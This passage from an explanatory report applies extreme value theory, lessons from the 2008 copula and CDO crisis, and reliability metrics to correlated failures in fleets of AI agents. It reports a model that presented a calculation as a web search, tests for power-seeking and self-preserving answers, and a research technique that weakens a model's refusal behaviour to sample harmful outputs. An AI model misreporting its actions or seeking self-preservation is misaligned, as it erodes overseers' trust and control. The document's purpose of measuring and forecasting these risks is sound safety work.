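If the mean is infinite, the average of the observed losses never settles, however many are recorded. It tends to climb, because occasionally a new loss exceeds all the earlier ones combined. With a tail exponent α of 0.65, ten times as many losses typically add up to about 35 times as much. In a large sample, the total averages only about 2.9 times the largest single loss.

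Real losses have a limit, but it is so high that it barely helps an analyst estimate the average. With an α of 0.65, the average loss is about $360,000 if losses are capped at $1 billion and about $4 million if they are capped at $1 trillion. The analyst's estimate of losses in an ordinary year would therefore depend mostly on her assumption about the worst possible loss.

### Extreme value theory

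Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Engineers use it to plan for floods and waves higher than any on record. It starts from the fact that the largest of n independent losses is below x only if all of them are. If F(x) is the chance that one loss is at most x, and M is the largest loss, then

P(M ≤ x) = F(x)^n.

As n grows, this probability goes to 0 at any level that a loss can exceed, so statisticians shift or rescale M to keep it in view. For exponential losses with an average of 1, they subtract log n:

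P(M − log n ≤ x) = (1 − e^(−x)/n)^n → exp(−e^(−x)).

For Pareto losses of at least 1, they divide by n^(1/α):

P(M/n^(1/α) ≤ x) = (1 − x^(−α)/n)^n → exp(−x^(−α)).

Both results follow from the fact that (1 − c/n)^n approaches e^(−c) as n grows. According to the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, if the rescaled maximum of n independent draws has a limiting distribution that isn't concentrated on a single value, that distribution has one of three shapes.

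| Limiting type | Typical source | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | Exponential, normal and lognormal distributions | exp(−e^(−x)) |
| Fréchet | Power-law tails, such as the Pareto | exp(−x^(−α)), for x > 0 |
| Reversed Weibull | Distributions with a firm upper limit, such as the uniform | exp(−(−x)^α), for x < 0 |

An analyst who keeps only each year's maximum throws away most of her data. A second theorem lets her use every loss above a high threshold u. For the same broad class of distributions, the amount y by which a loss exceeds u approximately follows the generalized Pareto distribution:

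P(X > u + y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail follows a power law with index α = 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), an exponential tail. If ξ is negative, losses have an upper limit.

The tail's shape matters most for losses far above the threshold. With an exponential tail and an average of $3,000, losses above $1 million average $1,003,000. With a Pareto tail and an α of 1.5, the average is three times whatever level the loss has passed, so losses above $1 million average $3 million and losses above $1 billion average $3 billion.

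Analysts often estimate α with the Hill estimator, which divides k, the number of losses above the threshold u, by the sum of log(Xᵢ/u) over those losses. A low threshold includes ordinary losses that the formula does not fit, while a high one leaves little data. With ten losses and an estimate of 1.5, the 95 percent confidence interval for α runs from about 0.7 to 2.6. At the low end of that range the mean loss is infinite, while at the high end both the mean and the variance are finite.

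### The shortage of AI loss data

Nobody has published enough measured losses from AI agents to estimate α for them. The nearest thing is a database of lawsuits kept by the firm Testudo, which counts more than 700 American lawsuits over generative AI from 2020 to 2025, according to the newsletter P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence. But the leading categories are patents, copyright and injuries tied to privacy violations, and a count of lawsuits doesn't measure the size of each loss. Known claims vary widely in size. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes a solar installer that sued Google for at least $110 million over false statements in its AI search summaries, and an airline that had to compensate one passenger whom its chatbot had misled. It also reports a scenario, which is not a forecast, from the AI insurance company AIUC in which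 a severe AI event causes about $100 billion in direct losses.

Insurers are poorly placed to fill the gap. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that they can't see which models their clients run, what the clients use them for, or whether clients have the safeguards they describe.

Cyber losses are a possible comparison, because they also come from failures in computer systems that may be trivial or vital. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites studies that put the tail index of cyber losses between 0.6 and 0.7. For banks' operational losses, such as fraud and system failures, it cites estimates between 0.7 and 1.2 for eight lines of business, six of them below 1, though only two significantly. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) also found that cyber losses from 2008 to 2020 mostly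 had infinite-mean tails, regardless of business sector.

These figures are a reason to take fat tails seriously for AI agents, but they don't measure how fat those tails are. The damage an agent's failures can do depends on what its operator lets it access. A single failure could do much more damage in a fleet with access to bank accounts than in one that runs the same model but can only edit drafts.

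### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Lacking a record of losses, researchers have applied extreme value theory to how close a model comes to misbehaving, which they can measure before release. Jones and colleagues define a request's elicitation probability, p, as the chance that a single answer to it is harmful. An ordinary test counts a thousand safe answers as a thousand passes, even though p may range from one in a billion to one in ten across the requests that produced them.

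The forecast concerns the highest values of p. Let Q_p(n) be the level that one request in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest p among n requests. To extrapolate it, Jones and colleagues turn each p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p).

The score rises with p and spreads out probabilities that are close to 0 or 1. A p of one in a million becomes −2.63, one in 10,000 becomes −2.22, and one half becomes 0.37. Any score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, so the extrapolation cannot produce a probability outside that range.

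Jones and colleagues then assume that the scores have the kind of tail that leads to a Gumbel limit, and that it is close to exponential. If S(ψ) is the share of requests with a score above ψ, the logarithm of S is then nearly a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

They fit the line by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test set. The slope a is negative, because higher scores are rarer. At the score Q that one request in n exceeds, S equals 1/n and its logarithm is −log n. Therefore −log n = aQ + b, and

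Q = −(log n + b)/a.

The formula printed in the paper has log n − b where it should have log n + b. If one test request in 100 has a p above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p above one in 10,000, the line through those two points has a slope of −5.68 and an intercept of −19.5. For n = 100, the corrected formula correctly gives a p of one in a million, while the printed one gives about 99 percent. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) uses the same method with the correct sign.

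The corrected line gives a p of 1.7 percent for the worst of 100,000 requests and 45 percent for the worst of a billion. A straight line in the scores means that −log p shrinks by the same factor, here 1.5, with each tenfold increase in requests. If the line stays straight that far, a model with no failures in a thousand tests could have a few requests in deployment that make it fail almost half the time.

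### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used up to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The models were versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, now long superseded. Most experiments measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence, because a model can compute that probability without generating thousands of answers.

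Across all the test sizes, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time, less often than in the 900-to-90,000 comparison described earlier. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since 72 percent of the forecasts missed by at most one order of magnitude, the other 28 percent must have missed by more than three on average. The method still did better than fitting a bell curve to all the scores, which had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk only 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the bell curve.

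The advantage was larger when the researchers forecast how often requests would exceed a fixed level of p. The straight-line method was off by a factor of about six on average, and the bell curve by a factor of several thousand. In a more realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each request and looked for useful instructions anywhere in them. When no test request had a p above one half but a later request did, the researchers had forecast this 75 percent of the time.

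The researchers also tested whether different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The predicted highest p was off by 0.05 on average. They caution that such answers might not match a model's behaviour in open-ended work. The simulated deployments in all these experiments were at most a thousand times the size of the test, so the forecast for a billion requests uses the method beyond the range where it was checked, as well as extending the line beyond the data.

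Schwarzer and Niekum traced the method's errors to three sources. Chance variation in the ten highest scores tends to make the forecast too high. Curvature in the tail can make it too high or too low. A rare kind of request missing from the test set makes it too low, sometimes far too low.

They then used the method to forecast the risk that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word, using real conversations marked as toxic in WildChat, a public dataset. With 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low for all eleven models. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was furthest off, the true figure was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to predict. Within one family, the factor was 55 for the smallest model, 5 for the next and 246 for the largest.

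A test set of 44 is very small, and choosing each model's worst deployment size makes the errors look larger. In other experiments with 5,000 test prompts, the forecasts were too high on average for four of five scores, though some of these, such as answer length, had little to do with safety.

Schwarzer and Niekum address this problem by training the model itself so that its tail is easier to extrapolate. This cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. On the toxic prompts, their first attempt turned most of the replies they checked into strings of asterisks. A gentler version left the models working and cut the squared error by a factor of about 3.

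### Estimating very small probabilities directly

The straight line is only as accurate as the probabilities it is based on, and measuring a p of one in 10,000 takes many samples. At that rate, there is a 95 percent chance that 500 ordinary answers will include no harmful ones. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) address this with importance sampling. They deliberately make an unsafe version of the model, collect its answers, and correct for its higher rate of misbehavior.

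They make the unsafe version by altering the model's internal activity as it runs, for example by weakening the pattern associated with refusing a request. Each harmful answer x then counts not as 1 but as the ratio

(probability of x under the real model) / (probability of x under the unsafe model).

To get an unbiased estimate of p, average these weights over all the answers, counting harmless ones as 0. Suppose the unsafe model gives a harmful answer one time in ten, and each such answer is 1,000 times less likely under the real model. Of 500 answers, about 50 are harmful, each with a weight of 0.001, so the estimate is about 0.05/500, or one in 10,000.

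If the two models differ too much, a few answers with enormous weights will dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the unsafe model with the real one, or let the unsafe model write only the first few words. They choose the combination that should make the estimates vary least. Their results matched those of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

Testing a model with one answer per question can miss most of the questions it will sometimes answer harmfully. Researchers put 313 harmful questions to five small open models without trying to bypass their safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it answered 1.6 percent of the questions harmfully. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each question, at least one was harmful for 74 percent of the questions. For Phi-4, the figures were 1 and 27 percent.

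Innocently rewording a question could also change p by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading prejudice, Phi-4's chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19 percent with the worst of 25 paraphrases. A developer who tests only one wording of each question may therefore miss most of the risk.

Angell and colleagues also used their estimates of p to predict the worst case among new requests. If F(τ) is the share of test requests with a p of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. To test this, they randomly split 7,725 paraphrases and used 30 percent to predict the rest. The predictions were close, but the test was fairly easy, since nearly every original question must have had paraphrases in both groups. The method also doesn't extrapolate, so it gives no chance of a p higher than the highest in the test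 set. Jones and colleagues' line can go further, and combining the two methods could help, with importance sampling supplying the probabilities and the line extrapolating from them.

Importance sampling of this kind requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of which answers are harmful. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single questions to models that do not reason at length, so its value for agents that take hundreds of steps is still unknown.

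*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event from a model's answers alone. It approaches the event through a series of less rare ones. If 10 percent of prompts pass a first level of severity, 10 percent of those pass a second, and so on for four levels, one prompt in 10,000 passes the last. At each level, the program makes small changes to the prompts that passed and keeps the new ones that still pass, so it doesn't have to sample at random until a one-in-10,000 event occurs. The researchers estimated the chance of extremely long answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, among other models, with as few as 200 queries. But their prompts came from a mathematical procedure that picks word fragments near random points, and they warn that the probabilities are not estimates of what happens in deployment.

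### Where the extrapolation breaks

The formula F(x)^n assumes that the observations are independent. For a series in which dependence fades with time, such as a fleet's daily losses, statisticians correct it with the extremal index, θ:

P(M ≤ x) ≈ F(x)^(θn).

The extremal index, θ, lies between 0 and 1. The maximum of n dependent values behaves like the maximum of θn independent ones, and 1/θ is the average number of extreme values in a cluster. Suppose losses exceed some level on one day in 1,000 on average. If the days are independent, the chance of at least one such day in 1,000 is 63 percent. If a lasting fault makes these days come in runs of 20 on average, θ is 0.05 and the chance falls to about 5 percent. Nearly three years without such a day would then be normal, and the first one would typically be followed by many more.

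The extremal index does not correct an analysis that treats instances hit by a common shock as separate observations. The instances all fail on the same day, so they are never far enough apart for their dependence to fade. An analyst should add up the losses from each incident or each day and fit the tail to those totals, which leaves far fewer data points than failures.

Test requests can be dependent too. If a test set consists of 50 paraphrases of each of 20 questions, its ten highest scores may all belong to one question. The line then measures how much wording matters for that question and provides almost no information about questions outside the test set.

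Models and their uses also change. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes recent conversations with an existing model and has a new model write the next reply. This makes the test requests about as realistic as possible, and most forecasts of how often the new model would misbehave were within a factor of two to five. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. It was for cases where the model used the web browser as a calculator but presented this as a search. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real software, rather than from a change in what users asked. Williams and colleagues still list new applications, new tools and world events as changes that could make past conversations a poor guide.

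They also acknowledge that a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. The simulation would have about a 10 percent chance of including such a failure, yet a billion real conversations would contain about 100. Extrapolation helps only if milder versions of the failure show up in the test scores. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that test and deployment scores can have almost identical distributions, by two standard measures of difference, and still be arbitrarily far apart at the extreme.

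A test set may contain no trace of what triggers a common shock. If an overnight software update misleads 10,000 agents, a test set drawn from last month's requests has no example of the update, so the ten highest scores come from unrelated contexts.

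## What did credit models before 2008 get wrong about joint defaults?

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks and rating agencies used mathematical models to estimate how many borrowers might default at once. Based on the results, they sold pools of risky American home loans as some of the safest investments in the world. When house prices fell, far more borrowers defaulted together than the banks and agencies had expected.

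### Why a senior tranche is a bet on correlation

A mortgage-backed security entitles investors to the payments on a pool of home loans. If every investor holds an equal share, the security is as risky as the average loan. A bank can create a safer security from the same pool by dividing the investors into ranked layers called tranches. The junior tranche takes the first losses, and the senior tranche loses nothing until losses have wiped out every tranche below it. A collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, applies the same method to a pool of bonds, loans or other securities.

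*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains the effect with two bonds. Each bond has a 10 percent chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and otherwise pays $1. A bank pools them and sells two claims of $1 each. The junior claim pays only if both bonds pay, and the senior claim pays unless both default. If the defaults are independent, the senior claim has a 1 percent chance of failing and the junior claim a 19 percent chance. If the bonds always default together, both claims have a 10 percent chance of failing, so seniority gives the investor no extra protection.

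Between these extremes, the senior claim fails with probability p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is each bond's chance of default and ρ is the failure correlation. If p is 10 percent, raising ρ from 0 to 0.1 nearly doubles the senior investor's risk, from 1 to 1.9 percent, and slightly reduces the junior investor's. The average loss on the pool stays the same. Anyone who buys the senior claim as a safe investment is therefore relying on ρ being low.

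With three independent bonds, the safest claim fails only 0.1 percent of the time. Larger pools let a bank sell more of its claims as safe. Coval and colleagues cite a 2007 estimate by the rating agency Fitch that about 60 percent of such products had the top rating, AAA, compared with less than 1 percent of corporate bond issues.

### The one-factor model

The standard way to model joint defaults came from the probability theorist Oldrich Vasicek. MacKenzie and Spears (2014) date his work to between 1987 and 1991 in *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’*, a history based partly on interviews with the people who built the models. Vasicek's employer wanted banks to swap loans to spread their risks, and needed to know how often many of the loans would default together.

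Vasicek (2002), in *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value*, gives each borrower a hidden variable, V, that represents the value of the borrower's assets. It mixes a shared factor Y, such as the state of the economy, with a private factor Z:

V = √R Y + √(1 − R) Z.

Y and every borrower's Z are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. R, the asset correlation, is the correlation between any two borrowers' V's. Φ(x) is the probability that a variable with this distribution is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. A borrower with default probability p defaults when V is below Φ⁻¹(p).

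Once Y is fixed, only private luck remains, so defaults are independent. The model is therefore a mixture, like those used earlier for a fleet's daily failure rate. In a very large pool, the share of borrowers who default is almost exactly

Φ[(Φ⁻¹(p) − √R Y)/√(1 − R)].

A low Y means a bad year. To find the default share that a proportion α of years stay below, set Y to −Φ⁻¹(α):

default share = Φ[(Φ⁻¹(p) + √R Φ⁻¹(α))/√(1 − R)].

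Suppose p is 1 percent, R is 0.2 and α is 99.9 percent. Then Φ⁻¹(p) is −2.33 and Φ⁻¹(α) is 3.09, so the fraction in brackets is about −0.94/0.894, or −1.06, and the default share is 14.6 percent. If the loans were independent, the share in a large pool would be about 1 percent even in a year that bad.

The asset correlation R differs from the failure correlation ρ, which is only about 0.024 in this example. Most years have fewer defaults than average. The default share is below 0.5 percent in half of all years and above 7.5 percent in only one year in 100. If years are independent, a lender with ten years of records has a 90 percent chance of never having seen a year that bad.

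Despite its later name, the Gaussian copula, the model assumes a bell curve only for the hidden variables, not for losses. Vasicek calculates that with a p of 1 percent and an R of 0.4, the loss exceeded in one year out of 1,000 is 11 standard deviations above the average, compared with 3.1 for a bell curve. Vasicek also reports that the formula fitted simulated losses on a real bank's 479 loans fairly well, but this tested it against a more detailed model, not actual defaults.

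### What Li added

Vasicek's formula gives the number of defaults in a fixed period but not their timing. Li (2000), in *On Default Correlation*, modelled how long each borrower would survive before defaulting. Li points out that the correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes depends on the period. If a couple are both 50, the correlation between one dying within a year and the other doing so is very low, but both are practically certain to die within 100 years. For two companies in Li's example, the default correlation rises from 0.021 over six months to 0.038 over a year. A fleet's ρ can likewise depend on whether its operator counts failures by the hour or by the month.

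Li took each company's chances of default over time from the market prices of its debt, then joined them with a copula. If u and v are the chances that two companies default by certain dates, the Gaussian copula gives the chance that both do:

C(u, v) = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(u), Φ⁻¹(v); R).

Here Φ₂ is the chance that two bell-curve variables with correlation R both fall below the given levels. According to MacKenzie and Spears, Li borrowed the idea from insurance research on "broken heart" syndrome, in which the death of one spouse raises the other's risk of dying.

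Li also showed that CreditMetrics, a risk system from the bank J.P. Morgan, already used a Gaussian copula, though not under that name, so Li's paper extended an assumption that banks were already making. Investment banks' trading departments adopted the extended version because they had to keep adjusting their hedges against CDO losses, often daily, for many years. The rating agencies were slower. Standard & Poor's began using a one-period model in 2001 and moved to a version like Li's only in December 2005, while Fitch kept its one-period model.

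### Joint extremes and a single correlation

The Gaussian copula has no tail dependence. Tail dependence here is the chance that one borrower defaults given that another has, in the limit as each borrower's own chance of default shrinks to zero:

λ = limit of C(u, u)/u as u → 0.

For a Gaussian copula, λ is zero whenever R is below 1. Li's paper also lists a copula without this property:

C(u, v) = (1 − m)uv + m min(u, v).

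In the mixture model, two borrowers are tied to the same outcome with probability m and are otherwise independent, so λ equals m. The table compares this mixture, with m = 0.024, to a Gaussian copula with R = 0.2. Both give the same ρ for borrowers with a 1 percent chance of default.

| Each borrower's chance of default | Chance of default if another defaults, Gaussian | Chance of default if another defaults, mixture |
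|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.14% | 2.4% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.006% | 2.4% |

An analyst who studied only the risky borrowers in the first row could not tell the two copulas apart. If she then used the Gaussian copula for the safest borrowers, she could underestimate their risk of joint default by a factor of nearly 400. *Tail Behavior of Credit Loss Distributions for General Latent Factor Models* (Lucas, Klaassen and colleagues, 2002) had shown before the crisis that the tail of credit losses depends on the form of the model and on the tails of its risk factors.

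Users often simplified the model further by giving every pair of borrowers the same correlation. Traders would then run it backwards to find the correlation that would justify a tranche's market price. Since all tranches of a CDO depend on the same pool, they should have implied the same correlation, but the safest tranche always implied a higher one than the middle tranches. The companion paper *'A device for being able to book P&L'* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) reports that many modellers took this "correlation skew" as evidence that the model was flawed. But the skew could have had causes other than concern about joint defaults. One interviewee thought investors simply wouldn't study a complicated contract for the tiny return that was fair according to the model.

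During the crisis, the cost of insuring the safest tranches often rose so high that models could not reproduce it with any default correlation. Modellers restored the fit on most days by assuming that lenders recover less from each default when the economy is bad. Earlier models had usually assumed a fixed recovery of 40 percent, so they left out the tendency of defaults to rise and recoveries to fall in the same years.

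### Calm years and repeated pooling

A copula cannot correct for bad inputs. Securities backed by subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) dated only from the 1990s, so their record covered almost continuously rising house prices and one fairly mild recession. Rating agencies had too little data to estimate correlations between these securities and relied largely on judgement. In 2001, Standard & Poor's gave two securities backed by the same kind of loan a correlation of 0.3, the same as for two companies in one industry.

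That comparison was a mistake, because each mortgage security was already backed by a large pool. Pooling averages out individual risks, such as one homeowner losing a job, but leaves the shared risk of falling house prices. In Vasicek's model, a tranche of a very large pool fails whenever Y drops below a certain level. If many similar pools depend on the same Y, their middle tranches fail in the same years, so the correlation between those tranches is close to 1 even when the correlation between single loans is low.

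Banks nevertheless bought middle tranches, pooled them and divided the new pool into tranches, many of them rated AAA. Coval and colleagues simulated this process with 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5 percent chance of defaulting within five years, and investors recovered half its value if it did. The junior tranche of each pool took losses up to 6 percent of the pool, the middle tranche took losses from 6 to 12 percent, and the senior tranche took the rest. The researchers then combined the 40 middle tranches into a new pool and divided it in the same way.

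Each original middle tranche started with a 2.07 percent chance of loss and the lowest investment-grade rating. The table shows how the ratings changed when the researchers raised either the correlation within each pool, initially 0.2, or the bonds' chance of default. It omits the plus and minus signs from the ratings.

| Tranche | Initial rating | Correlation 0.6 | Default chance 7.5% | Default chance 12.5% |
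|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, middle | BBB | B | B | CC |
| Original, senior | AAA | BBB | AAA | BBB |
| Re-pooled, middle | AAA | C | BBB | Below the scale |
| Re-pooled, senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | B |

When the bonds' chance of default doubled to 10 percent, the original senior tranche lost only 0.01 percent of its expected payoff. The re-pooled middle tranche, which had started with the same AAA rating, lost half. Raising the correlation from 0.2 to 0.6 cut that tranche's expected payoff by a quarter.

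The simulation by Coval and colleagues made re-pooling look safer than it was, because it assumed that bonds in different pools defaulted independently. In a national housing slump, mortgages don't. The simulation's correlation of 0.2 also can't be the R in Vasicek's formula, because an R of 0.2 would give the original middle tranche about a 9 percent chance of loss and a rating below investment grade. Two analysts could therefore agree on "a correlation of 0.2", mean different things by it, and disagree about whether a security was safe.

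Based on historical records, Fitch's rating model assumed that 0.19 percent of AAA corporate bonds would default within ten years, and investors took a AAA rating on a CDO to mean the same level of risk. In 2007 alone, Moody's downgraded 14 percent of the AAA tranches it had rated in CDOs backed by mortgages and similar loans. Of 30 AAA tranches in such CDOs that Merrill Lynch sold that year, 27 later fell to junk. Some downgraded tranches may still have paid in full, but bonds with a true ten-year default risk of 0.19 percent should almost never become junk within a year or two. By August 2008, an index of 20 BBB mortgage securities issued in early 2007 had fallen from as high as 98 cents on the dollar to about 5.

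### Was the formula to blame?

In *Recipe for Disaster*, a widely read *Wired* article, Salmon (2009) blamed Li's formula for much of the crisis and argued that people ignored warnings about its limits because it made them so much money. MacKenzie and Spears defend Li and dispute the idea that modellers believed whatever results the formula gave. Five of the modellers they interviewed before the crisis gave an opinion of the Gaussian copula. Four were negative about it, and even the fifth acknowledged that the copula did not have fat tails.

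Banks kept using the model partly because everyone else did. Traders wanted the expected profit from a ten-year deal to count towards that year's bonus, and accountants were more willing to allow this if the valuation came from the market's standard model. Risk controllers used the same model to check whether a trade was properly hedged, so a trader with a better model could look reckless and lose money for years before being proved right.

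The desks that used the most advanced versions of the formula lost money in the crisis, but not enough to bring down a large bank. The ruinous losses came from CDOs backed by mortgage securities, on which Citigroup lost $34 billion, AIG $33 billion, Merrill Lynch $26 billion and UBS $22 billion. Many buyers of these CDOs relied on the ratings. A manager at one firm that ran such CDOs told MacKenzie that the firm had no correlation model of its own.

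Issuers could also download the rating agencies' software and adjust a pool until it got the ratings they wanted. Some used optimisation programs to find the highest-yielding securities that would still qualify, generally the ones that investors considered riskiest. These CDOs also displaced the traditional buyers of middle tranches, who had examined the underlying loans carefully. The market relied on an assumption of modest correlation, and in doing so helped to produce loans that defaulted together.

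This defence of Li is convincing, and it suggests that zero tail dependence was a secondary fault. A copula with fatter tails would still have given poor answers if its users assumed that house prices would keep rising. But the defence doesn't justify the correlation estimates. MacKenzie and Spears themselves treat the assumed low default probabilities and modest correlations as central to the crisis, because issuers could not have exploited the ratings so profitably if the agencies had assumed that mortgage securities would fail together.

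### How far the comparison with AI fleets holds

In a large fleet of agents, as in a large loan pool, independent failures average out, so the severity of the worst day depends on what the members share. Backups also resemble senior tranches. A developer who multiplies an agent's failure rate by its monitor's assumes that the two fail independently, just as the buyer of the senior claim on two bonds assumes that they default independently. If she then adds a second, similar monitor and multiplies again, she repeats the mistake of re-pooling tranches, because her calculation ignores the contexts in which all three fail.

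AI fleets have even shorter records than subprime mortgages did. Each new model version partly restarts the record, and Anthropic published system cards for both Mythos 5 and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 2026. Incentives could also be similar. If customers accept any model with a measured failure rate below some limit, a developer has reason to remove the failures that show up in tests and less reason to look for others.

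Agent fleets are clearly easier to test than pools of mortgages. Lenders couldn't put the same homeowners through repeated falls in house prices before lending to them, but a developer can repeatedly expose a model to a suspected trigger, as Anthropic did in its replay experiments. Developers still can't learn from such a test how many copies will meet the trigger at once, and they can only test triggers that someone has thought of.

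Even an obvious trigger of joint defaults can go untested. Coval and colleagues quote an investor's account of a March 2007 call with Fitch, in which the investor's colleague asked what would happen to the agency's model if house prices fell by 1 to 2 percent for an extended period. Fitch replied that the model would break down completely. Falling house prices were easy to imagine, so the agencies' failure to allow for them was not mainly a failure of imagination.

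A developer can also stop or repair every copy of a model at once, as xAI did when it switched off Grok, whereas no lender can recall a million mortgages. But mortgages usually go bad over months, while an agent can delete a database in seconds, so stopping every copy helps only if someone notices the problem before most of the damage is done.

No market puts a daily price on the chance that AI agents will fail together, as the market in CDO tranches did for corporate defaults, so operators can't use prices to detect doubts that other people might have. Such prices may be less informative than they seem. Several modellers told MacKenzie and Spears that CDO prices agreed with the standard model partly because everyone used it to set them. Prices in a market for fleet failures could likewise just reflect a shared benchmark if all the traders relied on it.

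The shared factor is also likely to be different. Senior tranches fail mainly in deep recessions, when investors are already losing money elsewhere. A fleet might fail while the economy is healthy, because of a new date format, for example. Insurers could then spread the loss across unrelated risks, as they do with hurricanes, unless the fleet did so much of the economy's work that its failure caused a recession. But an operator has no single indicator, like house prices, to watch.

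The operator also has little reason to expect the shared factor to follow a smooth bell curve. In the fleet of 100,000 instances described earlier, a common shock occurs roughly once every 270 years and makes about half the instances fail. Even if the operator knew the true average of ten failures a day and the true ρ of 0.025, and chose the R in Vasicek's formula to match them, R would be about 0.51 and the formula would predict a day with 40,000 or more failures only about once in 8,000 years.

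## Which reliability figures reveal correlated failure, and which hide it?

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 agents for 100 days and records 200 failures. In one possible log, the failures come at random, about two a day. In another, one agent fails on each of 99 days and 101 agents fail on the remaining day. The table gives eight figures for each log, assuming that every agent takes 100 actions a day and that each failure stops an agent for an hour.

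| Figure | Random failures | One bad day |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate per agent per day | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Failures per million actions | 20 | 20 |
| Mean time between failures | 500 agent-days | 500 agent-days |
| Uptime | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| Variance of daily failures divided by their mean | about 1 | 50 |
| Failure rate of an agent when another has failed that day | 0.2% | 5.1% |
| Failures on the worst day | about 6 | 101 |
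| Average failures on the worst five days | about 5 | 21 |

The two logs have the same success rate, failures per million actions, mean time between failures and uptime. Each of these figures is a ratio of totals, such as failures divided by actions, so it doesn't change when a failure moves from one day to another.

The mean time between failures is especially easy to misread. It is the total operating time divided by the number of failures, here 100,000 agent-days divided by 200, or 500 agent-days. At that rate a fleet of 1,000 agents averages one failure every 12 hours, but in the second log the operator has one a day and then 101 at once. Uptime would fall if repairs took longer on a day with many failures, but it still counts an agent as up while the agent is deleting the wrong files.

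### Figures that change when failures cluster

To calculate the variance-to-mean ratio, the operator divides the log into W equal periods, or windows, and counts the failures K in each. If K̄ is the average count, the ratio is

D = [Σ(K − K̄)²/(W − 1)]/K̄.

In the second log, K̄ is 2. The count differs from K̄ by 1 on ordinary days and by 99 on the bad day, so the variance is (99 × 1² + 99²)/99, or 100, and D is 50. If rare failures are independent, D is close to 1, and it falls between about 0.74 and 1.30 in 95 percent of 100-day logs. For a fleet of this size, the earlier variance formula gives a failure correlation ρ of about 0.05 when D is 50.

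The calculation needs only failure counts and the number of active agents in each window. The agent count matters because a fleet that does more work on weekdays also has more failures then, which raises D even if the failure rate never changes.

D also depends on the length of the window. If the 100 extra failures had come at 20 a day over five days, D would be 9.6 with daily windows but 50 with five-day windows. A fault that spreads slowly from agent to agent could look mild in hourly counts, so it makes sense to try several window lengths.

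The failure rate given that another instance has failed is easier to interpret than D. In a fleet of N agents, it is

ΣK(K − 1)/[(N − 1)ΣK].

The numerator counts the pairs of agents that failed in the same window, and the denominator counts the pairs formed by matching each failed agent with every other agent. For the second log, the result is (101 × 100)/(999 × 200), or 5.1 percent, about 25 times the average rate. If the log also records each agent's model, tools and software version, the operator can compare pairs that share one of these with pairs that don't. A much higher rate among agents with the same database connector, for example, would be a reason to inspect the connector.

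The worst-window count is simply the largest K. It tells the operator how many repairs she has had to handle at once, but it depends on a single window and tends to rise as the log gets longer. Expected shortfall, a measure from finance, is the average over the worst share q of windows:

ES = (sum of the qW largest counts)/(qW).

With a q of 5 percent, the second log's expected shortfall is (101 + 4)/5, or 21. The operator can also calculate it from money lost instead of failure counts, which is often better. The review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes heavy-tailed severity as common among agents, with most failures harmless and a few catastrophic. Such a heavy tail also makes expected shortfall hard to estimate.

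All these figures need a bad day in the log, so none of them could have warned the operator before the 101 failures.

### Repeated attempts at one task

An evaluator can run the same task many times instead of waiting for a bad day. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) does this with simulated customer service. An agent talks to a customer played by another model and changes orders or flight bookings in a database. The attempt succeeds only if the final database is correct and the customer has received the necessary information.

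Programmers already used a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits someone who can test several drafts of a program and keep one that works. A customer gets only one attempt, so Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. If c of n attempts at a task succeed, the estimates for that task are

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k) and pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

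where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The evaluator then averages over tasks. For a task with eight successes in ten attempts, pass^2 is 28/45, or 62 percent, and pass@2 is 98 percent.

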